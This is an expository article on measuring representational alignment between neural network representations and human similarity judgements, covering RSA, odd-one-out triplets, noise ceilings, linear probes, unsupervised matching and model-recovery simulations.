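# Representational alignment with human judgements in fine-tuned neural networks

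## Network representations and human judgements of similarity

An artificial neural network converts each input into lists of numbers before producing an output. The more similar the lists for two inputs are, the closer together the network places those inputs. Representational alignment is the degree to which these distances match people's judgements of which things are alike. Engineers usually alter networks after their first training. They retrain them for new tasks, remove parts of them to save computing, and in some experiments damage them on purpose. If an altered network regains its old accuracy, that alone doesn't show whether it again places things that people find alike close together, because networks can represent inputs quite differently and still give the same answers.

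### Representations and their geometry

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes on the result, called its activation. An image classifier takes a photograph's pixel values as input and produces one score for each kind of object it can recognise. The photograph's representation at a given layer is the list of activations in that layer. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 used in much of the early work, the last layer before the scores has 4,096 units, so each photograph's representation there is a list of 4,096 numbers.

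Such a list is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain activity this way, with one dimension for each neuron, and the description also applies to the units of a network. The representational geometry is the pattern of distances among the points. Researchers record it in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of items. No unit in AlexNet corresponds to a particular unit in another network or to anything in a person, but researchers can still compare them by making a dissimilarity matrix for each from the same photographs and correlating the matrices. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

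A toy example shows why the geometry of a network's representations contains more information than its answers. In a layer with a single unit, the activation might be 1 for a cat, 2 for a dog and 9 for a candelabra. With boundaries at 1.5 and 5.5, the output layer classifies all three correctly. If retraining moves the dog to 8 and the boundaries to 4.5 and 8.5, the network still makes no mistakes, but the dog's nearest neighbour is now the candelabra instead of the cat. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, compare this to two sorting algorithms that work very differently but produce the same sorted list.

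Reading distance as dissimilarity has some justification inside the network, because later layers respond in nearly the same way to nearly identical lists of activations. On the human side, the idea comes from psychology. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) describes a theory in which the mind locates each object by its values on dimensions such as colour, shape or category, and two objects seem less alike the farther apart they are.

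The psychologist Amos Tversky rejected this geometric picture in 1977, citing evidence that human similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem of context with the question of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Robert Nosofsky replied to Tversky in 1986 that distances fit human judgements very well once each dimension has a weight that suits the context. With enough weight on colour, the red circle is closer to the red square, while enough weight on shape puts it closer to the blue circle. Weights deal with context better than with asymmetry, since under any one set of weights the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.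 Work on networks has mostly treated the geometric picture as a good enough approximation.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning change

Training adjusts the weights in those weighted sums. It usually starts from random weights, and a procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. In ordinary training, the geometry is a by-product of whichever weights reduced the error, not something anyone specifies.

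Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large and general collection of data. Fine-tuning trains the resulting network further on new data or a new objective. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning by its starting point, since gradient descent begins from the pretrained weights instead of from scratch, and those weights carry information from the earlier data to the new task. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, call pretraining followed by fine-tuning the dominant paradigm in computer vision.

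How much fine-tuning changes a representation depends on which weights change. Fine-tuning often adds a new output layer with small weights, and according to *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), the earlier weights may then change relatively little because most of the adaptation happens in the output layer. Freezing every layer except the output layer leaves the geometry of the earlier representations unchanged, even if accuracy changes. Fine-tuning the whole network can change which aspects of the input the representation captures. However, a large change in the weights need not change the geometry much, because geometry depends on the distances between the points that represent the inputs. Stretching the points along one direction changes those distances, but rotating them all together preserves them.

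### Perceptual and conceptual judgements

People judge similarity in more than one way, and a network can match one kind of judgement but not another. Perceptual judgements concern how things look. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. People took about three seconds per answer. The team kept the patches small partly so that the meaning of the scene would have less influence. Because participants could still choose which aspect of similarity to attend to, the team added a stricter test with a correct answer, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still uses both tasks to measure low-level perception.

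Conceptual judgements concern what things are. People asked to pick the odd one out of a cat, a dog and a candelabra will normally choose the candelabra, even if it is the same shade of brown as the dog. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and vision models both reliably pick the cake. A network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of people's odd-one-out choices that the distances between its representations reproduce.

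The border between the two kinds is blurry. Colin and colleagues separate fine-grained judgements, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, from coarse ones, such as whether a buffalo is more similar to a spider than to grass. They class fine-grained judgements as lower-level visual similarity, though someone who knows butterflies presumably also uses that knowledge to compare them.

### Brain recordings and the goals of AI systems

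Brain recordings and similarity judgements are different targets for comparison with a network. Mur and colleagues had 16 people arrange 96 photographs of objects by similarity, and compared the result with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same photographs. The scans covered the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual pathway. Dissimilarities from the judgements and the scans correlated at 0.39. Both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the divisions between humans and other animals and between man-made and natural objects were stronger in the judgements.

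More surprisingly, the human brain region resembled the same region in monkeys more closely than it resembled the human judgements. The result held after the team added noise to the cleaner data sets to match the noise across all three, so unequal noise is an unlikely explanation. A network could therefore move closer to the brain recordings while moving further from human judgements. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) makes separate comparisons to human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgements. Agreement with brain recordings is called brain alignment.

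In discussions of AI safety, "alignment" usually refers instead to whether a system's goals or values accord with those of people. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this value alignment and suggest that work on representations might one day contribute to it. Representational alignment does not by itself imply value alignment, since a classifier whose distances among animals and furniture exactly match a person's may have nothing that could be called a goal.

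### The first comparisons

Early studies tested whether the representations of networks trained only to classify photographs predicted human similarity judgements. Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths reported a first comparison in 2016, using photographs of animals. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues widened the range to 92 images of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts, each cut out and set on a grey background. Sixteen people each spent an hour dragging the images around a circular arena on a screen, placing similar things close together. The instructions deliberately did not specify which properties should determine similarity.

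The team used two networks, AlexNet (8 layers) and VGG-16 (16 layers), both trained on 1.2 million photographs to assign one of 1,000 labels. For each layer, they used 84 of the images to fit weights that made the layer's distances match the human dissimilarities as well as possible, then predicted the dissimilarities among the remaining eight. In both networks, the last layer predicted them best and accounted for most of the variation that any model could have explained, given how much people's judgements differ.

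To find out what was missing, the team built other models from verbal labels. One group of people listed visual features of the objects ("eye") and categories they belonged to ("animal"), and another group checked which labels applied to each image. The last layer of each network explained human similarity judgements better than nearly all of the feature models. Every category model explained them better than any layer of either network, except the model that used only very narrow categories such as "great dane". Adding a network layer to the full category model did not improve it.

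This comparison was uneven because people had supplied the categories, and 15 of the 16 participants reported arranging the images by category. It still shows that the networks captured the visual features but were weaker on the broad groupings. Jozwik and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) note in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* that 120 of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds. Training on such labels rewards a network for telling breeds apart, but does not directly reward it for placing dogs nearer to horses than to chairs.

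Peterson and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They assembled six sets of 120 photographs (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set) and had people rate pairs within each set from 0, not similar at all, to 10, very similar. Each set yields 7,140 pairs, and with ten ratings per pair the total came to 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. Their model of the similarity between photographs *i* and *j* multiplies the two activations of each unit *k* and adds up the products:

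s(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · f(i, k) · f(j, k)

Here f(i, k) is the activation of unit *k* for photograph *i*. Every weight wₖ equals 1 in the raw comparison, while the team fitted the weights to the human ratings for the adjusted comparison. Euclidean distance gave essentially the same raw results. The table shows the proportion of variance in the ratings explained by VGG, the best of the four classifiers the team tried.

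| Image set | Raw | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Without reweighting, the network's distances match human ratings fairly well for animals and poorly for furniture. When the team drew the animals as a map and as a family tree, the human ratings produced distinct clusters and a sensible taxonomy, but the raw network distances produced neither. Reweighting restored most of both. However, the figures for new pairs overstate the method's performance, because a photograph in a test pair could already have appeared in other pairs during the fitting, an objection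 that Jozwik and colleagues had raised to the 2016 study. With entirely new photographs, the gains are smaller but do not disappear. Weights fitted to one domain also transferred badly to another. Those fitted to fruits explained 14 per cent of the variance for animals, compared with 58 per cent for the network without any fitting.

The two studies differ on which network layer best matches human judgements. Jozwik and colleagues found the best match in the final layer of scores, while Peterson and colleagues found that the match peaked one layer earlier and then fell. Peterson's match peaked at the same layer for the mixed set as for the other five sets, so the wider range of objects in Jozwik's 2017 study probably doesn't explain the difference.

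Early results also suggested that a more accurate network may not match human judgements more closely. VGG-16's top label is wrong for 29.5 per cent of test photographs and AlexNet's for 42.6 per cent, yet Jozwik and colleagues found that VGG-16 explained the human judgements no better. Peterson and colleagues found that VGG did slightly better on average, though most of the classifiers performed about equally well.

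### Why researchers want the match

Psychologists are interested in network representations as a model of the mind. Peterson and colleagues point out that experiments on how people learn categories have relied largely on artificial stimuli, such as coloured shapes, because the mental representation of an ordinary photograph is so hard to determine. A network provides a candidate representation for any photograph. To test whether this representation could do more than predict ratings, the researchers sorted new photographs into groups, using either the raw or the reweighted similarities, and had people learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on the reweighted similarities more accurately.

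Others care about alignment because they have to rely on the networks. Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that when items cluster in a representation, whatever reads that representation can easily group them and disregard their differences. The geometry therefore gives some indication of how learning about one item will generalise to others. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. A user who labels one lizard "animal" expects the label to extend to other animals, but in such a network it may extend to the fruit. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists practical benefits that researchers have linked to closer alignment, including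 learning from few examples and making errors more like those that people make.

These purposes set different standards for a network that has lost and regained its accuracy. A psychologist can fit new weights to the altered representation and use the result as a model, so it may be enough for the activations to retain the relevant information. But this fitting does not change the network's behaviour, so anyone who has to predict how the network will generalise needs its unadjusted distances to match human similarity judgements.

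## How agreement with human judgements is measured

A score for representational alignment depends on what researchers ask people, which layer of the network they compare with the answers, and whether they use the network's distances as they are or first fit weights to the human data. Two networks that match people equally well under one set of choices can get very different scores under another.

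### Odd-one-out triplets

The largest collection of human similarity judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs covering 1,854 object concepts with everyday English names. A participant sees photographs of three objects and clicks on the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. An initial release contained 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended it to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. They recruited participants online and paid them ten cents for every 20 triplets. A typical answer took just under three seconds. The team discarded about 15 per cent of the responses because they came from people who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who gave inconsistent personal details.

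The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so even the larger collection covers less than half a per cent of them. It does cover every pair of objects, on average about eight times, with various third objects. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process drawings, defines the similarity of two objects as the share of their joint appearances in which participants chose the third object as the odd one out. With about eight appearances per pair, that share is very coarse. Hebart and colleagues therefore fitted a model that describes each object by 66 non-negative numbers, which represent properties such as being colourful or related to animals. The model predicts about 64 per cent of individual choices and gives a similarity for every pair, including pairs with few responses.

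The task is easy to explain and involves no rating scale. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that participants need not interpret a scale in the same way, or even be able to say how similar two things seem to them. However, each response records only which pair was closest, not by how much. Random triplets also provide little information about fine distinctions, such as those between animals. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only about one triplet in a thousand would consist of three animals.

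Participants also choose their own criterion. They were told to focus on the objects but not what makes an object the odd one out, so one person may judge by colour and another by use. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separates these criteria with an adapted version of the task. Some participants pick the two items that look most alike, others pick the two that are conceptually most similar, and others pick the two they would expect to find together. The THINGS responses mix all of these criteria in unknown proportions.

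### Arrangements, ratings and distorted images

In multi-arrangement, participants drag pictures around the circular arena described earlier, placing similar ones close together. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) developed the method in *Inverse MDS* to save time. Rating every pair among *n* items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. In the arena, moving one picture changes its distance from all the others at once.

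However, a single flat arrangement cannot express every pattern of similarity. For example, participants cannot show that four items are equally dissimilar, because four points on a screen cannot all be the same distance from one another. Participants therefore arrange the whole set first and then a series of subsets. An algorithm chooses each subset to gather more evidence about the pairs with the weakest evidence so far. These are often pairs that the participant first placed close together, because a small placement error distorts a short distance more than a long one. If all the faces ended up in one corner, a later screen might show only faces, and the participant would spread them across the whole arena. The analysis then rescales the arrangements to match one another and averages the distances for each pair.

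Kriegeskorte and Mur tested the method on four people and 12 shapes. Dissimilarities from two sessions a few days apart correlated at 0.93, and they correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those from two methods in which people judge one pair at a time. These results are encouraging, but the sample was tiny and shapes are simpler than photographs. A more basic limitation is that people may weigh properties differently when they see only faces than when they see faces among tools, in which case a single dissimilarity matrix can only be a compromise between these contexts.

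Pairwise ratings, such as the 0-to-10 ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected, record a degree of similarity for each pair separately, so they can capture judgements that no arrangement of points could reproduce. But a participant's idea of what a 6 means may change during a long session, since they can't see their earlier answers, and different people may use the scale differently. The method also becomes impractical for large sets. Rating each pair in THINGS once would take 1.7 million ratings.

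Two-alternative choices between distorted images measure a narrower kind of similarity, because both alternatives come from the same patch and people never compare different objects. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these choices, using distortions such as blur, noise and compression, as well as the flaws that image-processing networks introduce. People were free to choose which aspect of similarity to judge by, but this seems to have mattered little, because the methods that best predicted their choices also did best on the stricter same-or-different test, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

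### Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy

To obtain an odd one out from a network, researchers need a measure of similarity between representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues use cosine similarity:

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of activations for photographs *i* and *j*. The top of the fraction is their dot product, which Peterson and colleagues used for their raw comparison. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

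Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (4, 3) and a candelabra as (0, 6). The cosine similarity is 0.95 for the cat and dog, 0.60 for the dog and candelabra, and 0.32 for the cat and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human choices that this procedure reproduces. Researchers call it "zero-shot" here because they fit nothing to human judgements beforehand.

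Dividing by the lengths can change which item is the odd one out. Without it, the dot product is 15 for the cat and dog but 18 for the dog and candelabra, because the candelabra's list is long, so the cat would be the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always gave similar or better accuracy than the dot product. Other studies still use the dot product, including *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) and Muttenthaler and colleagues' later work on abstraction levels. Accuracies from different studies are therefore not always comparable. Fine-tuning can change the lengths of representations as well as their directions, so a comparison of a network before and after fine-tuning should use the same measure for both.

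### The noise ceiling

No model can match every human response, because people disagree. A knife, a table and a candelabra, for instance, have no obvious odd one out. To measure how much people disagree on THINGS, researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets. On average, 67.22 per cent of people gave the most common answer for a triplet, with a margin of about one point. This figure is called the noise ceiling, because a model that always gave the most common answer would reach it and no model could be expected to beat it.

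An accuracy of 50 per cent may look poor, but guessing already gives 33.33 per cent, and the ceiling is only 67.22. The share of the possible improvement that the network achieves is

(50 − 33.33) / (67.22 − 33.33) = 16.67 / 33.89 ≈ 0.49

so a score of 50 per cent covers about half the distance from chance to the ceiling.

The ceiling is an estimate, and Hebart and colleagues point out that it is slightly too high because the calculation always uses the most common answer in the sample. If people chose at random, the most common of three answers would still receive, on average, more than 40 per cent of 25 responses. Their estimates from different sets of triplets range from 67.67 to 68.91 per cent.

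These figures also describe agreement between people. When participants saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer 86.34 per cent of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the apparent noise comes from stable differences between individuals. A model of one person's judgements could therefore score well above 67 per cent.

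The human score that Zhang and colleagues report for distorted patches is not a ceiling in this strict sense. They score a method by the share of people who agree with it. If four out of five people prefer one version, a method that picks the same version scores 0.8. A person drawn from the same population would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, since that person sometimes sides with the minority. The human average over all the test sets is 73.9 per cent, and a method that always picked the majority's choice would exceed it.

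### Representational similarity analysis

Multi-arrangement and pairwise ratings yield a dissimilarity for every pair of items, so researchers can use representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead of scoring individual choices. They calculate the dissimilarity between the network's representations for every pair, for example as one minus the cosine similarity. They then put the human and network dissimilarities in two matrices and correlate the entries above the diagonals, since those below repeat the same values.

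Spearman correlation replaces the values in each list by their ranks, so only the order of the pairs matters. The network's distances can grow faster or slower than the human dissimilarities without lowering the score. The table shows an example with four items, whose six pairs are ranked from 1 (most similar) to 6 (least similar).

| Pair | Human rank | Network rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
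| Cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cat, bus | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog, car | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog, bus | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Car, bus | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When no ranks are tied, the correlation for *m* pairs with rank differences *d* is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89

A correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence when there are only four items. The six pairs are not independent, because each item belongs to three of them. Kriegeskorte and Mur allow for this with a randomisation test, which shuffles the item labels of one matrix many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as with the correct labels. Two of the 24 possible labellings of four items reach 0.89 (the correct one and the one that swaps the car and the bus), so random labels would do as well one time in twelve.

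### Linear probes and feature reweighting

A linear probe transforms the representations before the comparison. It multiplies each list of activations *x* by a square matrix *W*, whose entries researchers fit to human choices. Accuracy is awkward to use for this fitting, because a small change in *W* usually leaves every odd one out unchanged. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead use a softmax model, which gives each possible choice a probability. If *S* contains the similarities between the items *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that a person keeps the pair *a*, *b* together is

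p(a, b | i, j, k) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

With the cosine similarities from the earlier example, the probability of pairing the cat with the dog is 45 per cent. Multiplying all three similarities by ten raises this to 97 per cent without changing the odd one out. In the probe, the similarity of two items is the dot product of their transformed lists, (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ), so larger entries in *W* make its predictions more confident.

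The fitting procedure looks for the *W* that minimises

−(1/n) Σₛ log p(aₛ, bₛ | iₛ, jₛ, kₛ) + λ‖W‖²

The first part is an average over the *n* training triplets, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to what people chose. The second part, the penalty term, is a constant λ times the sum of the squared entries of *W*. For a layer with 4,096 units, *W* has almost 17 million entries, many times the number of judgements. Without a penalty, the model could fit chance patterns in the training triplets that don't hold for others. A larger λ pulls the entries towards zero, which makes the model's probabilities for the three possible choices more equal. The team tried values from 0.0001 to 1 for each network and selected one by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on some of the objects and testing on the rest.

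Muttenthaler and colleagues assign two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and discard every triplet that mixes the two groups. This removes two thirds of the 1.46 million triplets, leaving about 433,000 for training and 54,000 for testing, but it ensures that no test object has influenced *W*. If triplets were held out at random instead, objects seen in training would inflate the test score, as they did in Peterson and colleagues' results for new pairs.

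Feature reweighting is more restricted. Peterson and colleagues fitted one weight per unit, which corresponds to a probe in which every entry of *W* off the diagonal is zero (provided that the weights aren't negative). For 4,096 units, that means 4,096 weights instead of 17 million. Zhang and colleagues fitted one weight per channel, a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in the image, which came to 1,472 weights for VGG. Fewer weights reduce the risk of overfitting, but reweighting can only strengthen or weaken existing units. If the difference between animals and tools depends on a combination of many units, a full matrix can capture it, but separate weights may not.

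### Choosing a layer

The layer that matches people best depends on the measure. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the last two layers of many networks, the final scores and the layer just before them. For image classifiers trained in the standard way, the final scores consistently gave higher zero-shot accuracy. After a linear probe, however, the layer before them was nearly always better. The team notes that earlier studies found the best match to perceptual judgements in the intermediate layers of small networks.

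For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used most often in this research, Muttenthaler and colleagues report the better of the two zero-shot accuracies. The probe accuracies in their tables all come from the layer before the scores, so the difference between a classifier's zero-shot and probe accuracies may reflect a change of layer as well as the effect of the probe.

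It is reasonable to choose the best layer for each network, but researchers should select the layer on one set of objects and report the score on another. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. If ten layers matched people equally well, and each measured correlation had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would overstate the true correlation by about 0.08 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. It should also be small when researchers choose between two layers using a large set of triplets, but with a hundred photographs and sixteen layers, it could easily exceed the difference between two networks.

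Fine-tuning often replaces the output layer, so a network may have 1,000 output scores before fine-tuning and ten afterwards. Comparing the two output layers reflects the change of labels as much as any change in the rest of the network. Comparing the layer before the output is fairer, provided that the researchers choose it in advance or apply the same selection rule to both versions of the network.

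### What zero-shot and probe scores reveal

Zero-shot scores measure how well the existing geometry of the representations agrees with human judgements, while probe scores measure agreement after a learned linear transformation. Fine-tuning can change the first without changing the second. For example, suppose fine-tuning replaces every representation *x* by *Ax*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. If *A* is a rotation, the zero-shot score stays the same. If *A* stretches some directions and squeezes others, zero-shot accuracy can fall a long way. But if *W* was a good probe for the old representations, *WA*⁻¹ is exactly as good for the new ones. The penalty term complicates this slightly because it discourages the large entries needed to undo a strong squeeze.

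If zero-shot accuracy falls after fine-tuning while probe accuracy holds, the network has probably kept the information behind human judgements but changed how much weight it gives each part. If both fall, the network has either lost some of the information or now represents it in a way that no linear transformation can extract. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not try non-linear transformations, so their probes cannot distinguish these two explanations.

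Zero-shot accuracy and probe accuracy can also rank trained networks differently. Across the networks in that study, the two scores correlated at 0.77 for the penultimate layer. AlexNet had a higher zero-shot accuracy (50.5 against 46.7 per cent) but a much lower probe accuracy (53.8 against 60.6 per cent) than one large version of CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions.

Fitting a probe does not change the network's behaviour, so the zero-shot score is the better guide to how a repaired network will generalise. The probe score is more useful for working out what the damage or retraining did.

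### Matching without known pairs

RSA compares the network's distances from the dog with people's distances from the dog, so it requires knowing in advance which items correspond. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested whether the pattern of distances alone is enough to work out which object in the network corresponds to which object in the human data. In their survey of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an earlier method, from 2002, by Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky that matched the concepts of two systems without starting from any known pairs.

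The method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. *D* holds the human dissimilarities and *D′* the network's, and Γᵢₖ is the extent to which human item *i* is assigned to network item *k*. The total is small when items that people find far apart are assigned to items equally far apart in the network. The matching rate is the percentage of objects whose strongest assignment is to the same object. A random pairing gets one object right on average, however many there are. The category matching rate also accepts any other object from the right category, such as a different animal for the dog, and is about 15 per cent by chance.

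In the example with the cat, dog, car and bus, this adds information that the correlation of 0.89 does not provide. With the ranks as dissimilarities, the correct pairing and the one that swaps the car and bus fit equally well, and all 22 others fit worse. The distances are therefore enough to distinguish animals from vehicles and the cat from the dog, but not the car from the bus.

Takahashi and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in real networks, using all 1,854 THINGS objects. Under RSA, networks trained on labelled photographs correlated with the human data at about 0.4, as did most of those trained without labels. Under unsupervised matching, some of the networks trained with labels matched around 10 per cent of the objects, while none of those trained without labels did better than chance. Most of the networks trained without labels did form broad clusters that resembled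 human categories. This coarse structure probably raised their RSA correlations, because most pairs in a varied set come from different categories. With 20 equal categories, about 95 per cent of pairs would. A retrained network could likewise regain most of its old correlation by restoring the broad categories, even if individual objects had changed places within them.

A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The search often gets stuck on an assignment that no small change improves, so the team ran it 500 times for each network from random starting points. The assignment with the smallest total still left many label-trained and caption-trained networks at chance. Most of these reached about 10 per cent only when the team picked the run with the highest matching rate, which requires knowing the right answers. The team simulated the same selection with random assignments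 and found that luck could not account for the 10 per cent. A network can therefore contain a good match that the search fails to identify without the right answers. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), which compares colour similarities from people and from language models, reports RSA correlations alongside matching rates, and doing the same seems sensible for altered networks.

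## Simulations that test the measures

In a simulation, researchers generate judgements from a network of their choice and check whether the measure identifies that network. They can't do this with real judgements, because nobody knows in advance which network is closest to people. Researchers can also train networks to compute known features and check whether the measure rates networks that compute the same features as similar.

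### Recovering a known network

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested linear probes in this way on the THINGS odd-one-out task. They used 20 vision networks, including image classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks trained on images with captions. For each network, they fitted a square matrix *W* to about 4.5 million human responses. They followed the method of Muttenthaler and colleagues except for the penalty term, which pulls *W* towards a multiple of the identity matrix instead of towards zero. With a very strong penalty, the probe therefore gives the network's zero-shot predictions.

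A fitted network's answers might be far more or far less consistent than people's, so the researchers rescaled each network's similarities until its most probable choice had an average probability of 67.8 per cent. This was their estimate of how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. Earlier recovery tests mostly used network activations without noise, which is an easier problem.

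In each simulation, one of the 20 fitted networks served as the generator. Avitan and Golan drew random triplets that were not in the human data and sampled one answer to each from the generator's probabilities. They fitted a new matrix *W* to these synthetic answers for each of the 20 networks, including the generator, then selected the network that best predicted answers about images left out of the fitting. With 20 generators and 30 random draws for each, they ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data. Selecting a network at random would identify the generator 5 per cent of the time.

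The model that generated the data ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand triplets. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, which is closer to the size of an ordinary experiment, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million.

Avitan and Golan tested whether networks with more units win because their matrices have more entries to adjust. They reduced every network to its 500 principal components (the directions along which its representations vary most), which made all the matrices the same size, but recovery did not improve. Adding ten more networks lowered the plateau to about 70 per cent. They also ran an easier test, checking only whether the winner had the same kind of training objective as the generator. There were only three kinds, and the two matched 73.7 per cent of the time.

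The mistakes followed a pattern in which the ResNet-50 version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first on answers that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on answers from their own fitted versions.

### Fitting pulls networks towards one geometry

Another network can predict a network's answers better than the network itself does, even though the matrix that produced those answers would predict them as well as anything could. This can happen because the new fit must recover that matrix from noisy answers, while the penalty keeps it near the network's original geometry. Recovering the matrix should be hardest for networks that the first fit changed the most. Avitan and Golan measured this change as one minus the correlation between a network's dissimilarity matrices before and after fitting to the human data. The table gives the change for five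 of the networks, with their accuracy on the human responses in per cent.

| Network | Zero-shot | One weight per unit | Full matrix | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (classifier) | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 0.21 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (captions) | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 | 0.17 |
| VGG-19 (classifier) | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 0.34 |
| SimCLR (no labels) | 38.8 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 0.48 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (classifier) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 | 0.62 |
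| Mean of all 20 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 0.44 |

The dissimilarity matrices of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, and the correlations were much higher afterwards. Every network also moved closer to VICE, a model fitted directly to the THINGS responses and used as a stand-in for human geometry. This is expected when 20 networks are fitted to the same responses, but it means that the fitted versions have lost much of what distinguished them.

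A regression across the simulations supports this explanation. Other networks more easily outperformed generators that had shifted further, and candidates that had shifted less were better at predicting other networks' answers. The CLIP network that was so often mistaken for the generator had shifted least. Generators whose fitted representations spread their variance over many dimensions were also harder to identify. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only 20 networks.

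The table also shows that fitting can change a ranking. VGG-19 beats SimCLR by eight points zero-shot but loses to it by about one point with a full matrix, and the gap between the best and worst of the 20 networks shrinks from 17 points to 9. When Avitan and Golan gave *W* fewer free entries or left it out, the simulations identified the generator more often, but the networks predicted human judgements less well.

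The exact recovery rates depend on which networks are in the set, and the simulations cover only one behavioural task. They are also an easier test than a real experiment, because the true generator was always among the candidates, whereas the human mind never is.

### The case for flexible fitting

Avitan and Golan give two reasons for fitting. Even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to weight every feature exactly as they do, and people differ from one another. The best defence of fitting builds on the second reason. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) developed it for brain recordings in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They allow a network exactly as much flexibility as it takes to predict one individual's responses from another's, because a stricter method would reject some real members of the population.

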